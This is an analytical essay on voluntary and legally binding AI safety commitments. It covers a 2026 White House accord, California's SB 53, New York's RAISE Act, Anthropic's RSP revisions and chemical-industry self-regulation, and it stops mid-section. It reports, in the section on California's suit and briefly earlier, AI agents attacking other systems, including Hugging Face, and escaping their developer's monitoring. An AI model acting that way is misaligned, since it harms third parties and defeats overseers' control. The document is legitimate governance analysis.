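Reports differ even on the document's title. Mascellino (2026) calls it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Two other reports call it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities": webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which quotes the text at some length, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The date, signatories and contents match, so both titles evidently refer to the same document, which has one page of text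 and one of signatures.

The companies agreed to set up four layers of checks:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, covering cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
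- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

They also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. The text states that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

Stan (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign* that the accord sets no penalties and no timeline. It also describes who should check a company's work but sets no limit on how much risk is acceptable. Trump called it "morally binding". Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, quote him as saying that the companies would be "policing each other".

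A signatory could still face some legal risk. If it told customers that an outside auditor had checked its models when none had, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could treat the claim as deception. But Duball noticed that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA and left out the FTC.

### Who wrote it, and why then?

*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, got the idea for the pledge from a conversation with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner the week before the signing. Zuckerberg then discussed it with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and circulated a draft before the White House lunch where the executives signed it. Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials helped shape the text.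 Meta declined to comment to Politico.

The EU's code took about ten months from its opening meeting to its final text, while the accord took about a week. The speed helped because the companies had just disclosed a series of incidents in which their models broke into other systems, and Congress was not close to passing a law. But a text that six rivals can accept within a week is unlikely to require any of them to change much. OpenAI's board, for instance, has had a safety committee since 2024.

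Segerson and Miceli's model would predict a weak offer in these circumstances. Trump opposed new legislation, and Congress was deadlocked. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president had praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them. The companies also wrote most of the text, which suggests they had most of the bargaining power.

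Companies still faced some threat of regulation. Three days after the signing, *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported that industry leaders were preparing for a Congress under Democratic control. Earlier that month, the administration had been considering proposals for a new AI regulator. *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Zuckerberg had called Trump about one of them. If companies expected tougher legislators or a new regulator, a voluntary scheme already in operation would help them argue that stricter rules were unnecessary.

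That motive is an inference. The signatories themselves said that safety earns trust and that the industry needed something it could agree on quickly. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", and so did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had been the most prominent advocate of slowing down, though the two may have meant different things. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, contrasted Amodei's remark with one by David Sacks, a Trump adviser, who treated the work as already finished.

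Outside commentators disagreed about the accord. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, called it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but noted that it left other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Pascal's objection is hard to answer in the case of a company that breaks its promises, because nothing in the accord would stop it. Londono's view is more persuasive if legislators later base a law on the four layers.

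### Companies that accept one code and refuse another

Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed the accord. Both companies had signed the EU's much longer code, so a general dislike of codes can't explain their refusal. Meta signed the accord but not the EU code.

A third voluntary scheme in the table comes from an executive order that Trump signed in June 2026. It invites developers to give the government up to 30 days to examine their most capable models before sharing them with other partners. Later that month, Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to such reviews, according to *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), which relied on *New York Times* reporting.

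| Company | EU code, August 2025 | US government reviews, June 2026 | White House accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Taking part | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Agreed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Taking part | Signed |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | Agreed | Signed |
| Microsoft | Signed | Agreed | Did not sign |
| Amazon | Signed | Not reported | Did not sign |
| Meta | Refused | Had not agreed | Signed |
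| Nvidia | Not among first signatories | Not reported | Signed |

Meta's record fits the cost comparison well. It stayed out of the two schemes that would have given a government detailed information about its models, and reportedly drafted the one that left checking to the companies and auditors they choose. Meta said it objected to the EU code's content, but its choices suggest it also cared about who would do the checking. Three decisions are not much evidence, though, and Meta's plans for its models changed between 2025 and 2026.

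Microsoft's and Amazon's decisions are harder to explain. Each may have wanted more time to study a text that a competitor had written, or seen little benefit in signing a document with no legal effect. They may also have expected the accord to prevent legislation without their help, which would be free-riding. Nothing in the reporting favours any one of these explanations. Their refusal doesn't mean that they do less about safety, since a company could have all four layers in place without signing.

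Nvidia probably gave up the least by signing. It develops some models of its own, but it earns most of its money by selling chips to the other companies on the list, so it had an obvious interest in reassuring the public without slowing them down.

### Joint promises and antitrust law

Companies that make a promise together also take on an antitrust risk that a company acting alone does not. American law forbids competitors from agreeing to unreasonable restraints of trade, and an agreement to release products more slowly could count as one.

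On 18 September 2026, eleven days before the accord, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Musk company that now includes xAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

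The subscribers may struggle to prove that any agreement existed. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, and that similar behavior by competitors isn't enough. Several chief executives could each say that a slowdown would be wise without having agreed to one.

A signed code is different because the signatures prove there was an agreement, so the dispute would be about whether the code restrains competition. A promise to hire an auditor hardly restrains competition, and it may help customers choose between products. The accord's regular meetings are riskier, since rivals who meet to discuss safety could easily start discussing when to release their next models.

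Antitrust authorities have reason to be suspicious of cooperation between competitors, even when its stated aim is to benefit the public. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers over a joint programme to develop pollution controls, accusing them of using it to delay fitting the equipment. The companies settled later that year.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that AI companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and an exemption from antitrust law. His suspicion is reasonable, since an exemption could protect an agreement that mainly helps the largest companies. But a company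 could sincerely want both, because it may expect regulation to take years and want permission to cooperate in the meantime.

AI companies may not need an antitrust waiver to work together on safety. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives them more room to do so than the debate suggests. For example, they can describe a planned arrangement to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

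Until they get that guidance, companies have a legal reason to prefer some promises to others. Lawyers can approve a joint commitment to audits and board committees without much difficulty. A joint commitment to delay a dangerous model would do more for safety in an emergency, but it is much closer to what the subscribers are suing over.

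## What happens to AI companies' safety policies when the law makes them binding?

A company can write its own safety policy without risking an antitrust suit, because it hasn't agreed anything with its competitors. But it can now break the law by not following that policy. Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to obey the safety policies they publish, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. Both states built their laws on frontier safety frameworks, the policies in which developers explain how they assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. Before these laws, a developer that ignored its framework risked little more than bad publicity and perhaps a claim of deception.

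### Company policies and the Seoul commitments

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. The policy relied on "if-then" commitments. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter protections against misuse and theft. Anthropic called each set of protections an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined, planning to define them once it knew more about the models that would need them.

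Anthropic (2026) later said it had hoped the policy would make its staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model. It also hoped that competitors would adopt similar policies, which might become industry standards or inform new laws. OpenAI published a framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

Later that month, 16 companies signed safety commitments at an international AI summit in Seoul, and four more joined afterwards. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that point.

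Nothing happened to companies that broke these promises. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve companies that had published safety frameworks. Six other signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published one.

### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. The main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

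California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires these large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe how the developer uses recognised standards, decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and reduces that risk. It must also cover outside evaluators, the security of unreleased models and the dangers of using models inside the company. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as one involving a cyberattack or a biological weapon, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

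SB 53 lets each developer decide how much of this risk to accept and which tests to run, then requires it to keep to what it wrote.

A developer can change its framework at any time and must review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of models. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in immediate danger.

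The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a large developer is following its framework, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

SB 53 lets a developer follow a federal rule instead of California's only for reporting incidents. The Office of Emergency Services must first find that the federal rule is at least as strict, and the developer must declare that it will follow that rule. Breaking the federal rule then counts as breaking SB 53. The developer must still publish a framework and comply with it.

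### How New York's law compares

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, which would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

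The final version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, dropped the ban and adopted much of California's text. It cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
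|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Revenue of the developers with the most duties | Above $500 million | Above $500 million |
| Must they follow their own framework? | Yes | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York also lets a new office in its Department of Financial Services write rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). This could be the most important difference between the two laws, because the office may be able to make vague duties more specific without new legislation.

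The federal government opposes both laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). But an executive order can't repeal a state statute, so overturning either law would take Congress or a court.

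### A reason to promise less

Suppose the developer Larkfield has grown large enough for SB 53 to apply, and its framework still promises four weeks of outside testing. Two weeks into a test, a competitor launches a better product, and Larkfield releases its model before the test is finished. Its rival Brackwater has promised one week of testing and completes it.

Larkfield tested its model for twice as long as Brackwater, but only Larkfield broke the law. Its lawyers will probably suggest promising only "an appropriate period" of testing in the next version of its safety policy, so that the attorney general would have to prove that two weeks wasn't appropriate.

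The main objection to enforcing self-written policies is that a careful company will promise less if the state can punish it for breaking a promise but not for making a weaker one. The company might keep testing for four weeks out of habit, but outsiders could no longer hold it to that.

The penalty on its own is probably too small to have this effect. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue, while three weeks of revenue is about $29 million. It might rationally break its promise and pay. Its lawyers would worry more about the cost of an investigation and the risk that customers or investors use a proven violation in their own lawsuits.

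Some pressures, though, push companies toward firmer commitments. California's SB 53 lists the topics a framework must cover, so a company can't leave it empty. Many developers have also signed the EU's code, which requires a more detailed framework. Customers and employees may expect firm promises too. But a framework can discuss every topic SB 53 lists and still commit the company to very little.

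### How much the frameworks promised

Most frameworks were already vague before SB 53 took effect. Stelling and her colleagues, who work mainly at the non-profit SaferAI, graded twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether the company stated the greatest risk it would accept for each type of harm. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100% and weighted the criteria by importance. A promise that the company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may consider" doing it.

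The table shows the results for five of the companies, with the median for all twelve.

| Company | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
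| Median of twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best practice among the twelve companies on each criterion. Most companies could therefore promise much more without inventing new practices, although a practice that suits Anthropic may be too expensive for a small developer.

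The low scores partly reflect the demanding benchmark, since aviation has had decades to develop its methods. The study also graded documents rather than behaviour, so a company with good habits and a short framework would score badly. The rankings are less reliable than the general picture. Another rater, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%, because it considered more than the frameworks. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

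The vague wording matters more for enforcement than the ranking does, because an attorney general would struggle to prove that a company failed to take "appropriate" action against a "severe" risk.

### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic supported SB 53, and in December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its RSP, to meet its duties under the law. Anthropic said the RSP would remain its "voluntary safety policy" and describe what it thought best practice should be, even where that went beyond the law.

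This is roughly what we would expect from the drafting incentive, which gives a company with ambitious plans good reason to keep them out of the document that the state can enforce. But having two documents may also have helped preserve those plans, because Anthropic didn't have to limit the RSP to what its lawyers could guarantee.

A policy that a developer calls voluntary can still create legal risk. SB 53 bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whichever document they appear in. Anthropic could therefore face a penalty if its RSP described a safeguard that the company knew it didn't have.

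### The end of the pause commitment

On 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced the RSP with version 3.0. The new version dropped what Anthropic had called a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable. Most readers of earlier versions had taken this commitment to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards weren't ready.

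Anthropic's main reason was that its rivals had made no equivalent commitment. If it stopped while they continued, less careful developers might take the lead, and Anthropic would lose influence over safety. It also said that no single company could provide some of the protections its future models would need, citing a RAND report that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

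Another problem was that test results were often ambiguous, although Anthropic had expected them to show clearly when a model crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer easily argue that they were safe. But those tests didn't prove that the models were dangerous, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended.

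The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections in the first group and moved stronger security against theft by states to the second. It also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals that are explicitly not binding, and Risk Reports, published every three to six months, in which it assesses the overall risk from its models and explains its decisions to proceed.

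Williams and Freund assessed the policy for the research organisation GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They reacted badly to it at first, then became more positive. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep its commitment to pause and follow it, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the commitment but use an existing escape clause, which would tempt it to understate the risks it was adding. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why, which they thought was best.

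The escape clause shows that the old promise was weaker than it looked. The first RSP let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second version, from October 2024, let it do so if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They also noted that Anthropic had done little to correct people who thought the commitment was unconditional.

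Williams and Freund still worried that, without the commitment, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use its example as an excuse. They were also concerned that Anthropic sets its own goals and largely judges its own progress, since outside review of the Risk Reports is required only in narrow circumstances. They argued that a company that blames a lack of collective action should campaign harder for regulation, and thought Anthropic could have made more firm promises, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals.

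Their case for honesty is convincing but incomplete. A promise that a company doesn't expect to keep can mislead the public, and people who rely on it may not push for a law. But the old commitment also made it embarrassing to release a dangerous model, and admitting to a high risk in a report would probably be less embarrassing.

Anthropic has continued to revise the policy. In April it clarified that it could still pause if it thought that appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). Later that month it allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose its board, to request outside reviews of Risk Reports.

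### Did SB 53 cause the change?

The order of events doesn't show that SB 53 caused Anthropic to drop its pause commitment. The commitment was in the voluntary policy, not the one Anthropic wrote to comply with the law, so SB 53 gave the company relatively little reason to drop it. Anthropic itself attributed the change to too little regulation. Its lawyers may have worried that an unrealistic promise could count as a misleading statement, but there is no public evidence that they did.

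Anthropic had also loosened its policy before any of these laws existed. In 2024 it completed a set of safety evaluations three days after the RSP's three-month limit. It disclosed this and extended the limit to six months, saying that the old one led to rushed work. It also concluded that it needed to "incorporate more flexibility into our policies". In May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 protections, it narrowed their security part to exclude more kinds of insider attack.

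The late evaluation shows what legal enforcement might change. In 2024 Anthropic was three days late and only had to write a paragraph of explanation. If the same deadline had been in a framework under SB 53, the delay could have been a violation with a penalty of up to $1 million. A prosecutor would probably have ignored it, but most lawyers would probably remove the deadline rather than depend on that.

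### Changes at other companies

Other developers also revised their frameworks before SB 53 became law. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which resembles Anthropic's escape clause. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, from August 2025, left them out. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI's Grok 4 model, released a month earlier, had exceeded the draft thresholds in tests of hacking ability.

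In September 2025, about a week before Newsom signed SB 53, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks its framework monitors. It was then the only one of the twelve companies in the SaferAI study to cover all four main types of risk. However, its framework relied heavily on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Meta had published its first framework in February 2025, just before the Paris deadline. Its descriptions of how a model might contribute to a catastrophe were the most detailed in the study, but it scored only 15% on governance.

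These changes suggest that competition and inconvenient test results can lead companies to weaken their promises even without legal pressure. The law may still have had an influence, because companies could see regulation coming. xAI, for instance, signed the safety chapter of the EU's code a few weeks before publishing its final framework.

In February 2026, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, made the first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53. The group said OpenAI had broken its own framework when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan 2026, *Fortune*). OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability as high. The group argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

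OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. It said it was "confident in our compliance". The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

OpenAI wrote the disputed passage before SB 53 existed, so the ambiguity can't have been meant to avoid the law's penalties. But the dispute shows that ambiguity can help a company once its policy is enforceable, because the company can choose the reading that favours it and the state then has to convince a court that another reading is right. The dispute also gives OpenAI a reason to clarify the passage, though the company could do that by writing down the weaker requirement.

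### Can the law stop companies from quietly breaking promises?

Supporters of SB 53 think the greater danger is that companies will drop their promises when these become burdensome. Anthropic argued in December 2025 that the law ensures commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" as models improve or competition grows.

Companies' conduct before SB 53 gives some support to the case for making safety policies binding. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had weakened some commitments without a clear justification, so outsiders couldn't tell a sensible update from a retreat. SB 53 now requires companies to publish a reason for any material change. If xAI's draft had counted as a framework under the law, the company would have had to explain why it removed the thresholds. The law also requires large developers to have a framework, which six signatories of the Seoul commitments failed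 to produce. And it protects certain employees who report serious dangers or violations, so a company can't count on keeping a broken promise secret.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons and doesn't mention cyberattacks. The compliance framework Anthropic published two months earlier covers all three. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes these dangers, so Anthropic had to keep addressing them in the framework, regardless of what its voluntary policy covered.

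Under SB 53, a company can still abandon a promise if it publishes a reason, and the reason doesn't have to be a good one. AI companies could give the same kind of empty explanation that many British companies gave for departing from the corporate governance code. Anthropic's long explanation of version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy was far better, but the policy was voluntary, so SB 53 probably had little to do with that.

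The effect of enforcement may depend on the type of promise. If a company already has filters that block questions about biological weapons, it gives up little by promising to keep them, and the law makes that promise more durable. A promise to stop selling its best model in an emergency could cost it billions of dollars. Companies have the strongest reason to leave promises like the second out of their policies, though these would matter most in a crisis.

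### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face in July. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law. Both are much older than SB 53, which the caption does not cite even though the case looked like an obvious opportunity to use it.

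The state alleges in its complaint that hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it, days later. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant monitoring. According to the complaint, these statements were misleading and OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The state also says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

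An accusation that a company broke its own policies could also support a case under SB 53. The state may still be able to use the statute indirectly, because the ban on "unlawful" practices lets the state rely on violations of other laws. But the allegation that OpenAI misled the public does not depend on SB 53, because it is an ordinary deception claim, the oldest way of enforcing a voluntary promise.

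The older laws have practical advantages for the state. SB 53 provides for penalties, but Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. SB 53 also counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident mainly when it causes death or injury. These are plausible reasons for choosing the older laws, but the attorney general hasn't confirmed them.

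OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the attack. The court hasn't yet ruled on any of the allegations.

The deception claim raises the same problem as SB 53, since a company can reduce its risk by saying less. In November a group of non-profits filed a separate suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' own warnings at length, including one in Anthropic's stock-market filing that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe. If courts accept such warnings as evidence against the companies, executives will have a reason to speak less openly about the dangers of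 their products.

The nuisance claim is different because it doesn't depend on a promise. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the public has a right to, such as a clean river or a clear road. Californian cities and counties used this law against companies that had promoted lead paint, and the companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million. Bonta will have to persuade a court that nuisance law also covers the testing of AI models on a company's own computers. If he succeeds, a developer that published no safety policy could be as liable as one that published a detailed policy and broke it.

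## Do codes raise the safety floor or freeze it?

A code can change safety practice in three ways, often at once. Careless firms may improve until they meet it. Careful firms may cut back towards it, because they no longer gain much by doing more. And the code may fall behind what safety requires, so that even a firm that follows it does too little.

Suppose four firms score 20, 40, 80 and 100 on a scale of safety practice. They all adopt a code that requires at least 50, and the two weakest firms rise to 50. Customers now see little difference between the firms, so the two strongest each cut back to 60. The safety floor has risen from 20 to 50, but the average has fallen from 60 to 55.

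Whether the public is better off depends on which firms cause the danger. The code has helped if the worst firm causes most of the accidents, but it has probably done harm if the strongest firms make most of the product. For example, if the two leaders have 40% of the market each and the others 10% each, average practice weighted by sales falls from 78 to 58. AI may be closer to the second case, because a small decline at a company with the most capable models could matter more than a big improvement at a minor developer.

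A voluntary code can also lower average safety without raising the floor. If the two weakest firms don't sign and the two strongest cut back anyway, the floor stays at 20 and the average falls to 45.

### How far behind a code can fall

Suppose the level of practice that safety requires rises by 10 points a year, drafting a code takes one year, and a new version comes out every two years. The drafters aim for the level required on the day they start, say 50. By the time they adopt the code, the required level is 60, so the code is 10 points behind. Two years later, just before the next version comes out, the required level is 80 and the gap is 30 points. The drafters began the next version when the required level was 70, so adopting it cuts the gap to 10, and the gap starts growing again. On average, the code is 20 points behind.

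The average gap equals the yearly rise multiplied by the sum of the drafting time and half the time between versions. Cutting six months from the drafting would therefore reduce the average gap to 15 points, as would publishing a new version every year instead of every two. Time spent waiting for a regulator to recognise a finished text widens the gap as much as the same amount of drafting time.

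To keep this code from ever falling behind, drafters would have to aim ahead and require 80 when safety required only 50. Firms would object to paying for precautions that nobody needed yet, and the drafters would have to forecast the technology three years in advance.

An outdated code does little harm if firms do more than it requires. The best evidence on whether they do comes from the chemical industry.

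### What Responsible Care did to pollution

The US chemical industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices. They assessed their own progress, and for at least the first decade the association expelled nobody for falling short. The codes mostly prescribed activities rather than results. For example, a company could in theory meet one code's requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" by using less paper in its offices.

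That example comes from *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by King and Lenox, the first large statistical study of the programme. American factories must report their toxic releases to the Environmental Protection Agency, so King and Lenox could compare members with other chemical firms. The study covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

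Firms that polluted more than others in their branch of the industry were more likely to be members, as adverse selection would predict. But members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully. In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. The study is therefore good evidence that membership didn't speed up improvement, but weaker evidence that membership slowed it.

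The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After Responsible Care began, non-members started improving faster, while members kept improving at about their old rate. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn the attention of campaigners and others to firms outside it. If so, it raised the floor among firms that never joined. However, the government began publishing each plant's emissions at about the same time, which could also explain the change.

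This kind of research is difficult partly because firms choose whether to join. A firm that joins because it is struggling to cut pollution will compare badly with others whatever the programme does. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For example, local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might lead a company to join Responsible Care, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme, although nothing else had changed there.

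Across 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing nearly four years of progress.

The method assumes that a company doesn't use what it learns in New Jersey to clean up its plants in Louisiana. The size of the effect also seems to depend on the data and methods. In an earlier draft with fewer plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no average difference in pollution per employee, and they found increases of 7–9% in toxic air pollution per employee in only some of their tests. But neither version showed the improvement that the programme was supposed to bring.

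One explanation for why joining might make a firm pollute more is that membership reassured regulators and campaigners, so members felt less pressure to improve. Expelling firms that don't comply might prevent this. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) describes a study in which Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade-association programmes, covering more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. At least one programme tended to attract dirtier firms, and another tended to attract cleaner ones. The programmes that avoided attracting dirtier firms had a history of expelling members. But four programmes are too few to show that expulsion made the difference, and the study looked at which firms joined, not whether they improved afterwards.

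### Fewer accidents, but little gain from certification

Responsible Care seems to have been much better at preventing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same period and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. When they instead matched members' plants with similar ones outside the programme, the estimate was 0.66 accidents, which would still have saved $180 million a year.

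The contrast with pollution makes sense if firms follow a code most closely where breaking it would hurt them. An explosion can destroy a plant and embarrass the whole industry, whereas routine emissions mostly harm other people. AI developers may need little encouragement to protect their models from theft, but much more to prevent harm to strangers.

Responsible Care also added less to legal requirements over time. Debra Phillips, who managed the programme, wrote in 2006 that 87% of it had gone beyond what the law required in 1988, but only 25% did by 2002. The programme may have shown regulators what was feasible, so the decline isn't entirely a failure. But the decline left members with less to do beyond obeying the law, and Phillips acknowledged that their performance had levelled off in some areas.

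*Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) reported on Lenox's research, and the industry defended itself partly by saying it had already replaced the old codes. The new version required outside certification, which began in 2005 and which all members had to complete by the end of 2007. During the association's debate, some members had opposed this requirement, arguing that management systems hadn't been shown to improve performance and that certification would put paperwork ahead of ethics.

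Later studies give these members some support. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with other firms at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no statistically detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) also found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

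The likely reason is that auditors examined companies' management systems. In an earlier draft of the emissions study, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) explain that certification required a company to have a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, but didn't require any particular level of emissions. A company could therefore pass with a well-run system for pursuing modest goals. Certification may still have had some effect, because members knew from 2002 that audits were coming and may have improved before 2005.

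The programme still relies on this approach. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits and that members have cut sulphur oxide emissions by 45% since 2017. The report doesn't compare members with non-members, so it can't show how much of the cut the programme caused.

### What the more successful codes had in common

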